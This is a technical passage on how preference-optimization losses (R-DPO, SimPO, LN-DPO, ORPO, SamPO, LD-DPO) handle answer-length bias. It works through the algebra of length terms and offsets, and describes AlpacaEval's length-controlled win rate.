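*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) proves that if independent Gumbel noise is added to the implicit reward of each answer, the probability that the preferred answer's noisy reward exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold $\Delta$ is $\sigma(u - \Delta)$. The length term in R-DPO can therefore also be read as a threshold, with $\Delta = -\alpha D$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer may score up to 1 lower than the rejected answer and still count as a correct prediction, while one that is 100 tokens shorter must score at least 1 higher. The length term thus gives the longer answer an advantage during training that it no longer has afterwards.

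### Gradient weights

The length term changes a pair's weight in a gradient step from $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ to $\beta\,\sigma(-u-\alpha D)$. The table omits the common factor $\beta$ and uses $\alpha = 0.01$. Under plain DPO, all three kinds of pair would have the weights in the middle row.

| Preferred answer | $\alpha D$ | Weight at $u = 0$ | Weight at $u = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
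| Same length | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 100 tokens shorter | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

At the start of training, where $u = 0$, a shorter winner moves the policy 2.7 times as much as a longer one. As the policy learns, the ratio rises to 5.7 at $u = 2$ and approaches 7.4 for very large margins.

Park and colleagues interpret the term as an additional per-example learning rate that changes in proportion to the difference in length. The proportionality holds only for small gaps, because the weight must stay between 0 and 1. With a gap of 500 tokens and $u = 0$, a shorter winner has a weight of 0.993, almost twice its weight under plain DPO, while a longer winner has a weight of 0.007, about a seventy-fifth of its weight under plain DPO. When lengths differ a lot, R-DPO therefore works mainly by ignoring the longer winners.

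A learning rate usually affects how quickly a model reaches the optimum. The length term also moves the optimum, because the weight depends on which of the two answers won. Consider many pairs with a 100-token gap and no other relevant difference, and let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. At $u = 0$, each win for the longer answer pushes the policy towards length with weight 0.27, and each win for the shorter answer pushes it away with weight 0.73. The average push towards length is

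$$0.27\,p - 0.73\,(1-p) = p - 0.73$$

Under plain DPO it is $p - 0.5$. If the longer answer wins 73 per cent of the time, plain DPO pushes the policy towards longer answers, while R-DPO leaves the preference for length unchanged. If longer and shorter answers win equally often, plain DPO has no effect on length, but R-DPO pushes the policy towards shorter answers.

### A fixed offset in a logistic regression

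Statisticians call a term like $\alpha D$ an offset. Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum of inputs and estimates the weights from data. An offset is an input whose weight the analyst fixes in advance, so the estimated part only has to explain what the offset doesn't. In R-DPO the estimated part is the policy's margin $u$, which comes from a language model instead of a weighted sum.

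Suppose that the log-odds of a label consist of a part $Q$ unrelated to length and an amount $S$ for every token by which the preferred answer is longer. An ideal fit makes $u + \alpha D$ equal to $Q + S D$, so

$$u = Q + (S - \alpha)\,D$$

The policy's implicit reward keeps a length preference of $S - \alpha$ per token. The table gives examples for $S = 0.01$. The last column gives $\sigma(u)$, the policy's prediction without the length expert, for an answer that is 100 tokens longer but otherwise equal.

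| $\alpha$ | $S - \alpha$ | Predicted chance of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.01 | 73 per cent |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 62 per cent |
| 0.01 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | 27 per cent |

Park and colleagues found that with a large $\alpha$, the correlation between implicit reward and length on the training preference pairs became negative, as expected from the sign of this residual if $\alpha$ exceeds $S$.

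The formula is a poor guide to answers that the trained policy writes itself. According to Lamparth and colleagues, length still explained 19 to 37 per cent of the variance in implicit reward on such answers, in 11 of the 12 settings in which Park and colleagues used the penalty. Some of this is again an arithmetic effect of summing log-ratios, but the formula describes a fit to the labelled pairs, and the loss does not guarantee that the subtraction carries over to other answers.

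A single number $S$ is also a simplification. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how strongly the labels in the MultiPref dataset favour the longer answer. The log-odds of the longer answer were 0.91 where it had at least 1.25 times as many words as the other, and only 1.05 where it had at least three times as many. If the log-odds are about 1 whatever the gap, then with $\alpha = 0.005$ the margin that would fit the labels favours the longer answer by 0.5 at a gap of 100 tokens, is 0 at 200 tokens, and favours the shorter answer by 1.5 at 500. One value of $\alpha$ can therefore undercorrect some pairs and overcorrect others in the same dataset.

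### From log-odds to answer probabilities

The formula for the best policy contains the factor $\exp(-\alpha|y|/\beta)$, so each token multiplies an answer's relative probability by $\exp(-\alpha/\beta)$, compared with the policy that plain DPO would ideally learn from the same labels. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the per-token factor is $\exp(-0.05)$, or about 0.951. An extra 100 tokens multiply the relative probability by $\exp(-5)$, making the longer answer about 150 times less likely relative to the shorter one than under plain DPO.

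The same 100 tokens have a much smaller effect on the predicted label, adding 0.5 to the log-odds, which turns an even chance into 62 per cent. The difference comes from dividing by $\beta$, which here multiplies every reward difference by ten. Plain DPO amplifies a length preference in the labels in the same way. If $S$ is 0.005, an ideal fit makes an answer with 100 extra tokens about 150 times more likely, relative to a shorter one, than it was under the reference model. This also helps explain how a slight preference for length in the labels can lead to much longer answers, and it fits the finding by Park and colleagues that a smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

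The average length changes more when the lengths vary more to begin with. If the lengths of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, a factor of $\exp(-\alpha/\beta)$ per token lowers the mean by $s^2\alpha/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. With the values above, the mean falls by about 10 tokens if $s$ is 14, and by 80 tokens if $s$ is 40.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed offset on a different feature, the name a model signs its answers with. They started from a DPO policy that had learned artificial annotator biases. Its probability of signing with a name associated with women was 0.96, and with a name associated with Black people, 0.99. They turned this policy's answers into pairs that differed only in the name. Each pair appeared twice, once with each name as the winner, so the labels favoured neither. This is the case $S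 = 0$, in which the loss is lowest when the policy's margin is the negative of the offset.

To bring both probabilities to one half, the policy's log-odds had to fall by 3.39 for the first feature and 5.06 for the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the corresponding offsets are 0.34 and 0.51. After 1,000 training steps, the log-odds had fallen by only 2.24 and 3.68, and the probabilities were 0.74 and 0.75. Larger offsets increased the shift almost one for one, but it remained too small by a constant amount, which Ferrara and colleagues attribute to the limited training. When they allowed for this shortfall, the probabilities averaged 0.50 and 0.47 over three runs, and neither the length of the answers nor their judged quality changed noticeably. A fixed offset can therefore shift a policy by about the amount given by the formula, but training for an ordinary number of steps may leave the policy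 well short of the ideal fit. The same is probably true of $S - \alpha$ in R-DPO.

### A correction for bias or a price on tokens

The R-DPO loss can be derived from two different sets of assumptions about the annotators. Park and colleagues assume that the labels follow the reward $r$ and that the policy should maximize $r - \alpha|y|$. Ferrara and colleagues assume that annotators respond to the quality of an answer plus a bonus for some feature, and that the policy should maximize quality alone. If the feature is length and the bonus is $\alpha$ per token, their loss is the same as that of R-DPO. In both derivations, the reward behind the labels exceeds the reward for the policy by $\alpha|y|$, and the loss depends on the two rewards only through this difference.

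The two readings give different advice on how to choose $\alpha$. If the length term is a bias expert, $\alpha$ should equal the biased part of $S$. Suppose $S$ is 0.01, with 0.006 coming from annotators' preference for length itself and 0.004 from useful material that tends to come with length. Then $\alpha$ should be 0.006. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 would remove the whole correlation between length and the labels, and the policy would undervalue useful material, as with the answer that covers an extra case. On this reading, a choice of $\alpha$ implies a factual claim about the annotators, which may be wrong.

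If the length term expresses the developer's own preference for brevity, perhaps to save computation or the reader's time, $\alpha$ can be set to however much the developer values brevity. This reading doesn't require the labels to be biased, nor does it need the independence premise that bias experts rely on. A value of 0.02 would leave a residual of −0.01, which would mean that the developer cares more about brevity than the annotators care about length, not that the term overcorrects. A developer may also have both reasons, for example using 0.006 to correct the bias and 0.002 to save tokens. The loss contains only their sum, 0.008, so the two parts can't be recovered from it.

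The labels do not determine how much of the preference for a feature is annotator bias and how much is the policy's own, either. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raising the assumed bias of all annotators and lowering the policy's own preference for the feature by the same amount leaves the predicted probability of every label unchanged.

A term proportional to length fits a penalty on the cost of generating text better than it fits annotators' bias toward longer answers. That cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but in MultiPref the annotators' preference for the longer answer hardly grew with the gap in length. Replacing $\alpha D$ with a length expert that levels off as the gap increases would still give a product of experts, but the expert would no longer correspond to a penalty on single answers. If the difference between two answers' penalties depends only on the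 gap in their lengths, it has to be proportional to that gap. The two readings therefore give the same loss because R-DPO's length expert is linear.

The readings also differ on whether $\alpha$ should change when the developer changes $\beta$. An $\alpha$ chosen to match the biased part of $S$ can stay the same, because that part is a property of the labels. Someone who sets $\alpha$ by looking at the length of the output has to halve it when $\beta$ is halved to keep the term's effect on the policy the same, because the output depends on $\alpha/\beta$.

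In practice, developers mix the two readings. Park and colleagues derive the term as a penalty on length, but they use it to separate quality from length, as a bias expert would. Liu, Zhou and colleagues left the term out of the first of their three rounds of training because the best models on their benchmark wrote answers with an average length of about 2,000, and they saw no need to shorten answers before they reached that length. This choice fits the reading of the term as a penalty that keeps answers near a target length, since a bias in the labels would have needed correcting in the first round too.

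### Other losses of the same form

Amini and colleagues devised DPO with an offset for a different purpose. Their starting point is that some preferences are much stronger than others, for instance when the rejected answer is toxic. They therefore require a larger margin for clearer wins:

$$-\log \sigma(u - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\mathrm{score}(y_w) - \mathrm{score}(y_l)\big)$$

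The score may come from a classifier or from human ratings, and $f$ is an increasing function. If the score is minus the number of tokens and $f$ is the identity, then $\Delta = -\alpha D$ and the loss is the R-DPO loss.

Their offset normally has the opposite effect on the scored property. The preferred answer usually has the higher score, so $\Delta$ is usually positive and the second factor in the product gives the preferred answer less than an even chance. To compensate, the policy learns to favour the scored property more strongly than it would from the labels alone. When Amini and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, most of the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model came from DPO with an offset. In R-DPO the scored property would be brevity, and favouring brevity more strongly is the same as favouring length less.

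*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses one formula, $\sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$, for both DPO with an offset and SimPO, which has a constant target margin. Not every $\gamma$ in this formula is a length expert, since a constant $\gamma$ is the same whether the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser or 100 tokens shorter.

Multi-objective DPO is closer to R-DPO in purpose. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, developed it for goals that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, to which different users give different weight. The policy should maximize a weighted sum of rewards, but the labels reflect only one of them. With weights $1-w$ for the labelled goal and $w$ for a second reward $r_2$, the predicted probability of a label is

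$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{u}{1-w} - \frac{w}{1-w}\,\big[r_2(y_w) - r_2(y_l)\big]\right)$$

If $r_2$ is minus the number of tokens, the second term becomes $+\frac{w}{1-w}D$, which gives R-DPO with $\alpha = w/(1-w)$ and with $\beta/(1-w)$ in place of $\beta$. A length coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to a weight of just under 1 per cent on brevity. Zhou and colleagues show that the loss leads to the best policy for the weighted sum. This is a general form of the reading in which the labels correctly reflect their own goal and the developer decides how much the other goal matters. They add that the labels may even be random, in which case the policy learns only from $r_2$, much as the policy in the experiment with names learned only from the offset.

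Liu, Zhou and colleagues present their length term as a case of this method. They also note that token counts are a limited measure because a long answer need not be verbose, and suggest replacing the count with a reward model trained to recognize verbosity. Such a model would have to read the text, so as a bias expert it could, like Shen and colleagues' expert, remove useful content from the reward along with the bias.

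## Length-normalized losses and how far the reading holds

R-DPO keeps DPO's margin and adds a separate term for length. Several recent open models instead use length normalization, which divides each answer's score by its number of tokens. A normalized loss has no explicit length term, so it contains a length expert only if one can be separated from the score.

### Two losses that average over tokens

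Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. The name is short for simple preference optimization, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[A(y_w) - A(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad A(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

There is no reference model. The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin, by which the preferred answer's score must exceed the rejected one's.

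Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. Meng and colleagues also argue that it brings training closer to generation, which uses only the policy and, they say, roughly follows the average log-probability. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. The argument fits beam search and multiple-choice tests, where software often ranks finished candidates by their average. It fits ordinary sampling less well, because the chance of sampling an answer depends on the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, not their average.

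Dividing by length also addresses a separate problem. Every token's log-probability is negative, so without a reference model, a summed score falls with each extra token. To score a longer preferred answer above a shorter rejected one, training would have to inflate the probabilities of long sequences. Meng and colleagues report that without the division, their models wrote long, repetitive answers.

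Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, kept the reference model and averaged the log-ratio instead. They call the result LN-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y_w) - R(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad R(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

In their view, dividing by the reference model's probability partly corrects for length, but the variance of the summed log-ratio still grows with the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues added a similar variant to their experiments at about the same time. *Tulu 3* (2024) chose it over DPO and SimPO, and *Olmo 3* and *Limite 1B* use it with $\beta = 5$.

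This $\beta$ isn't comparable with the 0.1 common in DPO, because it multiplies an average. With $\beta = 5$, each token's log-ratio has a weight of 0.1 in a 50-token answer and 0.01 in a 500-token answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore gives the per-token constant its own symbol. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) notes that adding length normalization in effect reduces $\beta$. An experiment that adds length normalization without retuning $\beta$ therefore changes both the normalization and the effective $\beta$.

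Neither division follows from a reward objective as R-DPO's length term does. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives a loss without a reference model by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy. The reward then equals $\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels as in DPO. This gives SimPO's loss, but with summed log-probabilities and no margin. Çağatan and Akgün describe the averaging and $\gamma$ as later, empirical additions. They motivate the averaging as dividing $\beta$ by the answer's length, but doing this in the reward formula turns $\beta \log Z(x)$ into $\beta \log Z(x)/|y|$, which doesn't cancel when the two answers differ in length.

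### Splitting an average into a sum and a length bonus

The following test is plain algebra on the published losses, not a result from these papers. Let the preferred answer have $a$ tokens with an average score of $s$ per token, and let the rejected answer have $b$ tokens with an average of $t$. In SimPO the token scores are log-probabilities, and in LN-DPO they are log-ratios. Write $L = (a+b)/2$ for the mean length and $m = (s+t)/2$ for the mean of the two averages. Then

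$$as - bt = L(s-t) + m(a-b)$$

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. The left-hand side is the difference between the summed scores. Solving for the difference between the averages and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta(s-t) = \frac{\beta}{L}\,(as-bt) \;-\; \frac{\beta m}{L}\,(a-b)$$

This has the form of R-DPO's $u + \alpha D$. The first term compares summed scores, and the second is the length difference $D = a - b$ times the coefficient $-\beta m/L$. In SimPO, $m$ is negative, so the coefficient is positive and favours the longer answer, as in R-DPO.

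Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.9. The sums are −200 and −90, a difference of −110, while the averages differ by only −0.1. With $L = 150$, $m = -0.95$ and $\beta = 2$, the length coefficient is $2 \times 0.95/150$, or about 0.013 log-odds per token. The summed scores contribute $-110 \times 2/150 = -1.47$ to the margin, and the length bonus contributes 1.27 for the 100 extra tokens, which leaves −0.2 before $\gamma$. A length expert with this bonus as its log-odds would give the longer answer a 78 per cent chance of winning.

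The coefficient is close to the 0.01 in the R-DPO examples, but it isn't constant. If both answers were ten times as long with the same averages, it would be a tenth as large. The bonus depends on the length difference relative to the mean length, $(a-b)/L$, which can't exceed 2, so it levels off at 3.8 in this example as the lengths diverge, whereas R-DPO's term keeps growing with the gap. The coefficient also changes during training, because $m$ measures the policy's confidence in the two answers.

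The split isn't unique, either. With $b$ as the common length, $as - bt = b(s-t) + s(a-b)$, which gives a coefficient of $-\beta s/b$, or 0.020 in the example. Using $a$ instead gives $-\beta t/a$, or 0.009. The version with $L$ and $m$ is symmetric in the two answers, which is a reason to prefer it, but SimPO's loss doesn't determine which of the three to use. R-DPO doesn't have this ambiguity because the developer sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately.

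### Why the bonus is not a bias expert

R-DPO's coefficient can represent how much annotators favour each extra token. SimPO's coefficient reflects how improbable a typical token is under the policy, so it would be the same if annotators preferred short answers or chose at random. It offsets the penalty that each token adds to a sum of log-probabilities, which are negative.

The annotators' preference for length therefore stays in the labels for the policy to learn. Suppose that the longer answer wins 73 per cent of otherwise equal pairs. The policy enters the loss only through $s - t$, so with $\gamma = 0$ the best fit has $\beta(s-t) = 1$ in favour of the longer answer. The same holds for LN-DPO. With a suitable $\alpha$, R-DPO's best fit would instead have a margin of 0. *Limite 1B* states that dividing by length removes the length bias in DPO's reward. This is true of the bias that comes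 from summing over tokens, but not of bias in the labels.

The policy can also change the bonus. If the total log-probability of each answer in the example falls by 10, their relative probabilities stay the same, and so do the DPO and R-DPO margins. But the averages fall to −1.05 and −1.0, and SimPO's margin before $\gamma$ rises from −0.2 to −0.1. When the longer answer is preferred, the policy can therefore fit the label partly by making both answers less likely. When the shorter one is preferred, making both more likely has the same effect. The policy can't do this with a frozen bias expert, because changing the policy doesn't change the expert's prediction.

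The gradient shows the same difference. In DPO and R-DPO, the log-probabilities of the two answers have the same weight within a pair, and R-DPO's length term only changes how much the pair counts as a whole. In SimPO their weights are proportional to $\beta/a$ and $\beta/b$, or 0.01 and 0.02 in the example, so each token of the shorter answer counts twice as much as each token of the longer one.

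Among bias-expert methods, the closest to SimPO is the learned-mixin of Clark and colleagues, in which the main model computes a positive weight for the bias expert's log-odds. SimPO's coefficient is also positive and comes from the model being trained. However, the learned-mixin computes its weight with a separate function, while SimPO's coefficient depends on the same token probabilities that determine what the policy writes.

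One could instead treat the average score as the main model, since SimPO trains that quantity. Apart from $\gamma$, the prediction is then just $\sigma(\beta(s-t))$, so there is no second expert to discard.

### A coefficient that starts at zero

In LN-DPO, the token scores are log-ratios between the policy and the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every log-ratio is zero, and so are $m$ and the length coefficient. R-DPO, in contrast, already treats longer and shorter winners differently at the first step.

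The coefficient can later take either sign. The table uses $\beta = 5$, a 200-token preferred answer and a 100-token rejected answer.

| State of training | $s$ | $t$ | Part from summed log-ratios | Length coefficient | Part from length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both answers more likely | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.0013 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| Both answers less likely | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.0013 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

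The prediction for the label is the same in the last two rows, but the length term favours the shorter answer in one and the longer answer in the other. The annotators' bias presumably did not change between the two states, so the term can't represent it.

The last row may be the more common case. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) defines likelihood displacement as the preferred answers' log-probabilities falling while the loss goes down, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites about ten papers reporting that DPO tends to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. If LN-DPO does the same, its coefficient will usually have the same sign as R-DPO's.

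Some developers counteract the fall by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies LN-DPO with such a term at a weight of 0.5, and the margins grew to about 7. Suppose the extra term holds $s$ at zero, so the whole margin comes from a fall in $t$. Then $\beta m$ is −3.5. At a mean length of 150 tokens, the length coefficient has gone from zero to 0.023 without anyone setting it, and is larger than in the SimPO example.

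### Two claims of equivalence

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, state that maximizing a length-normalized reward is equivalent to maximizing the reward $r$ minus $\alpha|y|$, for a specific $\alpha$ that may depend on the prompt. The equivalence holds for finding the single best answer. Let $\alpha$ be the highest reward per token of any answer to the prompt. Then $r - \alpha|y|$ is zero for the answer with that reward per token and negative for every answer with a lower one, so both criteria choose the same answer.

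The equivalence holds only for the top answer, but preference training also needs comparisons among the others. Take three answers with rewards of 10, 4 and 30 and lengths of 10, 8 and 50 tokens. Their averages are 1, 0.5 and 0.6, so $\alpha$ is 1, and the penalized rewards are 0, −4 and −20. Both criteria rank the first answer highest, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. For a single pair, the identity above shows that the two rankings agree when $\alpha = m$, and $m$ depends on the prompt, both answers and the current policy.

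*DPO Unchained* (2025) derives both corrections by finding the single probability that best represents all the token probabilities in an answer. Measuring the mismatch with the KL divergence gives the geometric mean, whose logarithm is SimPO's average. Measuring it with the Itakura-Saito divergence gives the harmonic mean. The paper writes the logarithm of the harmonic mean as $\log \pi(y_i \mid x) + \alpha_i n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of tokens, and identifies this with R-DPO.

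The coefficient $\alpha_i$ varies from answer to answer, whereas R-DPO uses one constant for all answers. According to the proof, $\alpha_i$ lies between $\frac{n_i-1}{n_i}\log(1/p)$ for the most probable token and the same expression for the least probable one, so it depends on the policy's confidence, as $-m$ does in the identity. For example, if each of 100 tokens has probability 0.4, the geometric and harmonic means are both 0.4, so the supposed counterparts of SimPO and R-DPO give the same score, with $\alpha_i = 0.91$. R-DPO contains a length expert because its coefficient is fixed, whereas any score can be written as $\log \pi + \alpha_i n_i$ if $\alpha_i$ may differ between answers.

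### The target margin as a constant expert

SimPO's $\gamma$ can be separated exactly into its own expert, because the prediction $\sigma(\beta(s-t) - \gamma)$ is the renormalized product of $\sigma(\beta(s-t))$ and $\sigma(-\gamma)$. In the four main settings of Meng and colleagues, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6, so this constant expert assigned the rejected answer a probability of between 57 and 83 per cent of being preferred. This probability is the same for every pair in a given setting, regardless of the answers' lengths.

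This expert is also strange because it depends on the label. $\gamma$ always favours the answer that was rejected, unlike the home advantage in sports models to which Meng and colleagues compare it, which a forecaster can assign before the match. The probabilities of the two possible labels therefore don't add up to one. With equal averages and $\gamma = 1$, each is 27 per cent. *DPO Unchained* accommodates this with a theory of choice in which annotators may abstain, provided $\gamma$ isn't negative. The remaining 46 per cent would then be the chance of abstaining.

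The constant expert also strengthens whatever preference for length the labels contain. If the longer answer wins 73 per cent of otherwise equal pairs, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores 1 higher with $\gamma = 0$, and about 1.65 higher with $\gamma = 1$. If longer and shorter answers win equally often, the loss is lowest when their scores are equal, for both values of $\gamma$.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues doubt that $\gamma$ works as a home advantage, because adding one to DPO did not help in their experiments. They interpret it as a stand-in for a reference model whose average log-probabilities for the two responses differ by the same amount in every training pair. Conversely, Ahrabian and colleagues point out that LN-DPO resembles SimPO with a margin that varies by pair. In the notation above, that margin is $\beta(s_{\mathrm{ref}} - t_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$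 and $t_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the reference model's average log-probabilities.

Unlike $\gamma$, this margin doesn't depend on the label, so LN-DPO is an exact product of the policy's comparison of averages and a frozen predictor, $\sigma(-\beta(s_{\mathrm{ref}} - t_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. The predictor favours the answer that is less likely per token under the reference model. Developers drop it after training, as they would a bias expert. But it isn't a length expert, because it depends on the whole text and can give opposite predictions for two pairs with the same lengths.

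### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to do preference training without a reference model or a separate stage of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a small model only on the preferred answers in the helpful-harmless data and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. Their loss, odds ratio preference optimization, therefore adds a comparison to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

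Here $P(y) = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. The length normalization is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of $P$.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues show that when the preferred answer has the higher average, ORPO's comparison is close to SimPO's without a margin, with $\beta$ replaced by $1/(1-P(y_l))$. In the example with averages of −1.0 and −0.9, $P$ is 0.37 and 0.41, this $\beta$ is about 1.7, and the difference in log-odds is −0.16. The approximation is also good here, although the preferred answer has the lower average, and it gives a length coefficient of about 0.01 per token. As in SimPO, the coefficient depends on the policy's confidence, and in ORPO even $\beta$ does, so there is no separable length expert. The first term of ORPO's loss doesn't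 compare the two answers, so it isn't a factor in the prediction of the label.

### SamPO and LD-DPO

Two other methods leave DPO's log-ratios undivided and change which tokens count. Lu and colleagues call theirs SamPO, for down-sampled DPO. Let $k$ be the length of the shorter answer. At each step, SamPO draws $k$ tokens at random from each answer and computes the margin from those tokens alone:

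$$u_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{i \in K_w} d_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{i \in K_l} d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the tokens' log-ratios, and $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the two samples. The shorter answer keeps all its tokens. If the preferred answer is longer, the average margin over many draws is $\beta b(s-t)$, which equals DPO's margin $u$ minus $\beta s(a-b)$. SamPO therefore removes the log-ratios of the omitted tokens. These log-ratios depend on the text and the policy, and they are all zero at the start of training.

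Lu and colleagues also considered averaging and then multiplying by the mean length $L$ to restore the scale of DPO's margin. They preferred sampling because an average hides the variation among tokens. The rescaled average equals $u - \beta m(a-b)$ by the identity. This is closer to R-DPO than SimPO or LN-DPO are, because DPO's margin keeps its full weight in every pair and only the length coefficient varies.

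SamPO has no term for the annotators' preference, so the policy can learn that preference. In the MultiPref experiments of Ferrara and colleagues, the SamPO policy produced longer answers than the plain DPO policy.

LD-DPO, the length-desensitized variant by Liu, Bai and colleagues, keeps the tokens up to the shorter answer's length and discounts the rest. Call the discount factor $\rho$ (the paper uses $\alpha$). The modified log-probability of an answer is

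$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i \le k} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \rho \sum_{i > k} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is plain DPO, and with $\rho = 0$ the extra tokens have no effect, which has its own drawbacks. Liu, Bai and colleagues treat the extra tokens' probabilities as a mixture of a preference for verbosity and other preferences, and they recommend a smaller $\rho$ for models more sensitive to length. But $\rho$ applies equally to padding and to a useful last paragraph.

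If the reference model's log-probabilities get the same discount, the margin is $u - (1-\rho)\beta e D$, where $e$ is the average log-ratio of the extra tokens. The developer sets $\rho$ by hand, as with R-DPO's $\alpha$, but $\rho$ multiplies a quantity the policy controls. If the discount applied only to the policy's log-probabilities, the longer answer would start with an advantage of 5 log-odds, given $\beta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and 100 extra tokens at an average log-probability of −1.

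The table expresses each margin as a weight times the difference in summed scores, plus a coefficient times $D$. It omits SimPO's $\gamma$ and all of ORPO, which fits this form only approximately.

| Loss | Weight on the summed difference | Length coefficient | What moves the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Nothing during training |
| SimPO | $\beta/L$ | $-\beta m/L$, always positive | Lengths and the policy's log-probabilities |
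| LN-DPO | $\beta/L$ | $-\beta m/L$, zero at first | Lengths and log-ratios |
| Rescaled average | $\beta$ | $-\beta m$, zero at first | Log-ratios of both answers |
| SamPO, on average | $\beta$ | $-\beta$ times the longer answer's average log-ratio | Log-ratios of the longer answer |
| LD-DPO, both models discounted | $\beta$ | $-(1-\rho)\beta e$, zero at first | Log-ratios of the extra tokens |

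Only R-DPO has a separable length expert, but a developer could add one to a normalized loss. The prediction $\sigma(\beta(s-t) + \alpha D)$ would again be an exact product of two experts, with the average score as the main model and $\alpha$ free to account for the annotators' preference for length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* already combines LN-DPO's average with a different fixed offset, which depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner.

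## What the length term fixes

The algebra of a loss determines its best fit to the labelled pairs, but only experiments can show how long a trained model's answers are and whether they are good. The basic experiments on length terms date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Most of these experiments report a length-controlled win rate, a benchmark score that removes the effect of length much as a bias expert does.

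### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind most of these results, consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction, and a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a prompt can easily change it. The baseline model scores 50 per cent by definition against its own ordinary answers. It scored 22.9 per cent when asked to be as concise as possible and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible.

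To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the tested model wins is

$$\sigma\big(q + \phi \tanh(G/\tau) + \psi h_x\big)$$

Here $q$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, $h_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi$ is the weight of that difficulty for the tested model. $G$ is the tested model's answer length minus the baseline's, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of this gap. The function $\tanh$ runs from −1 to 1 and flattens for large gaps, so length can add at most $\phi$ to the log-odds. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit $q$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change the old scores.

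The last step is to delete the length term and average the remaining prediction over the 805 instructions. Suppose $q + \psi h_x$ is −0.5 for some instruction, and the length term is 0.8 because the answer is much longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts a 57 per cent chance of a win. Without the length term, it predicts 38 per cent, which is the estimate for answers of equal length.

With this correction, the baseline model scored 41.9 per cent with concise answers and 51.6 per cent with detailed ones, a much narrower range than before. Models with short answers rose in the ranking. For example, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and gained 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias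 toward long answers.

### An assumption shared by metric and method

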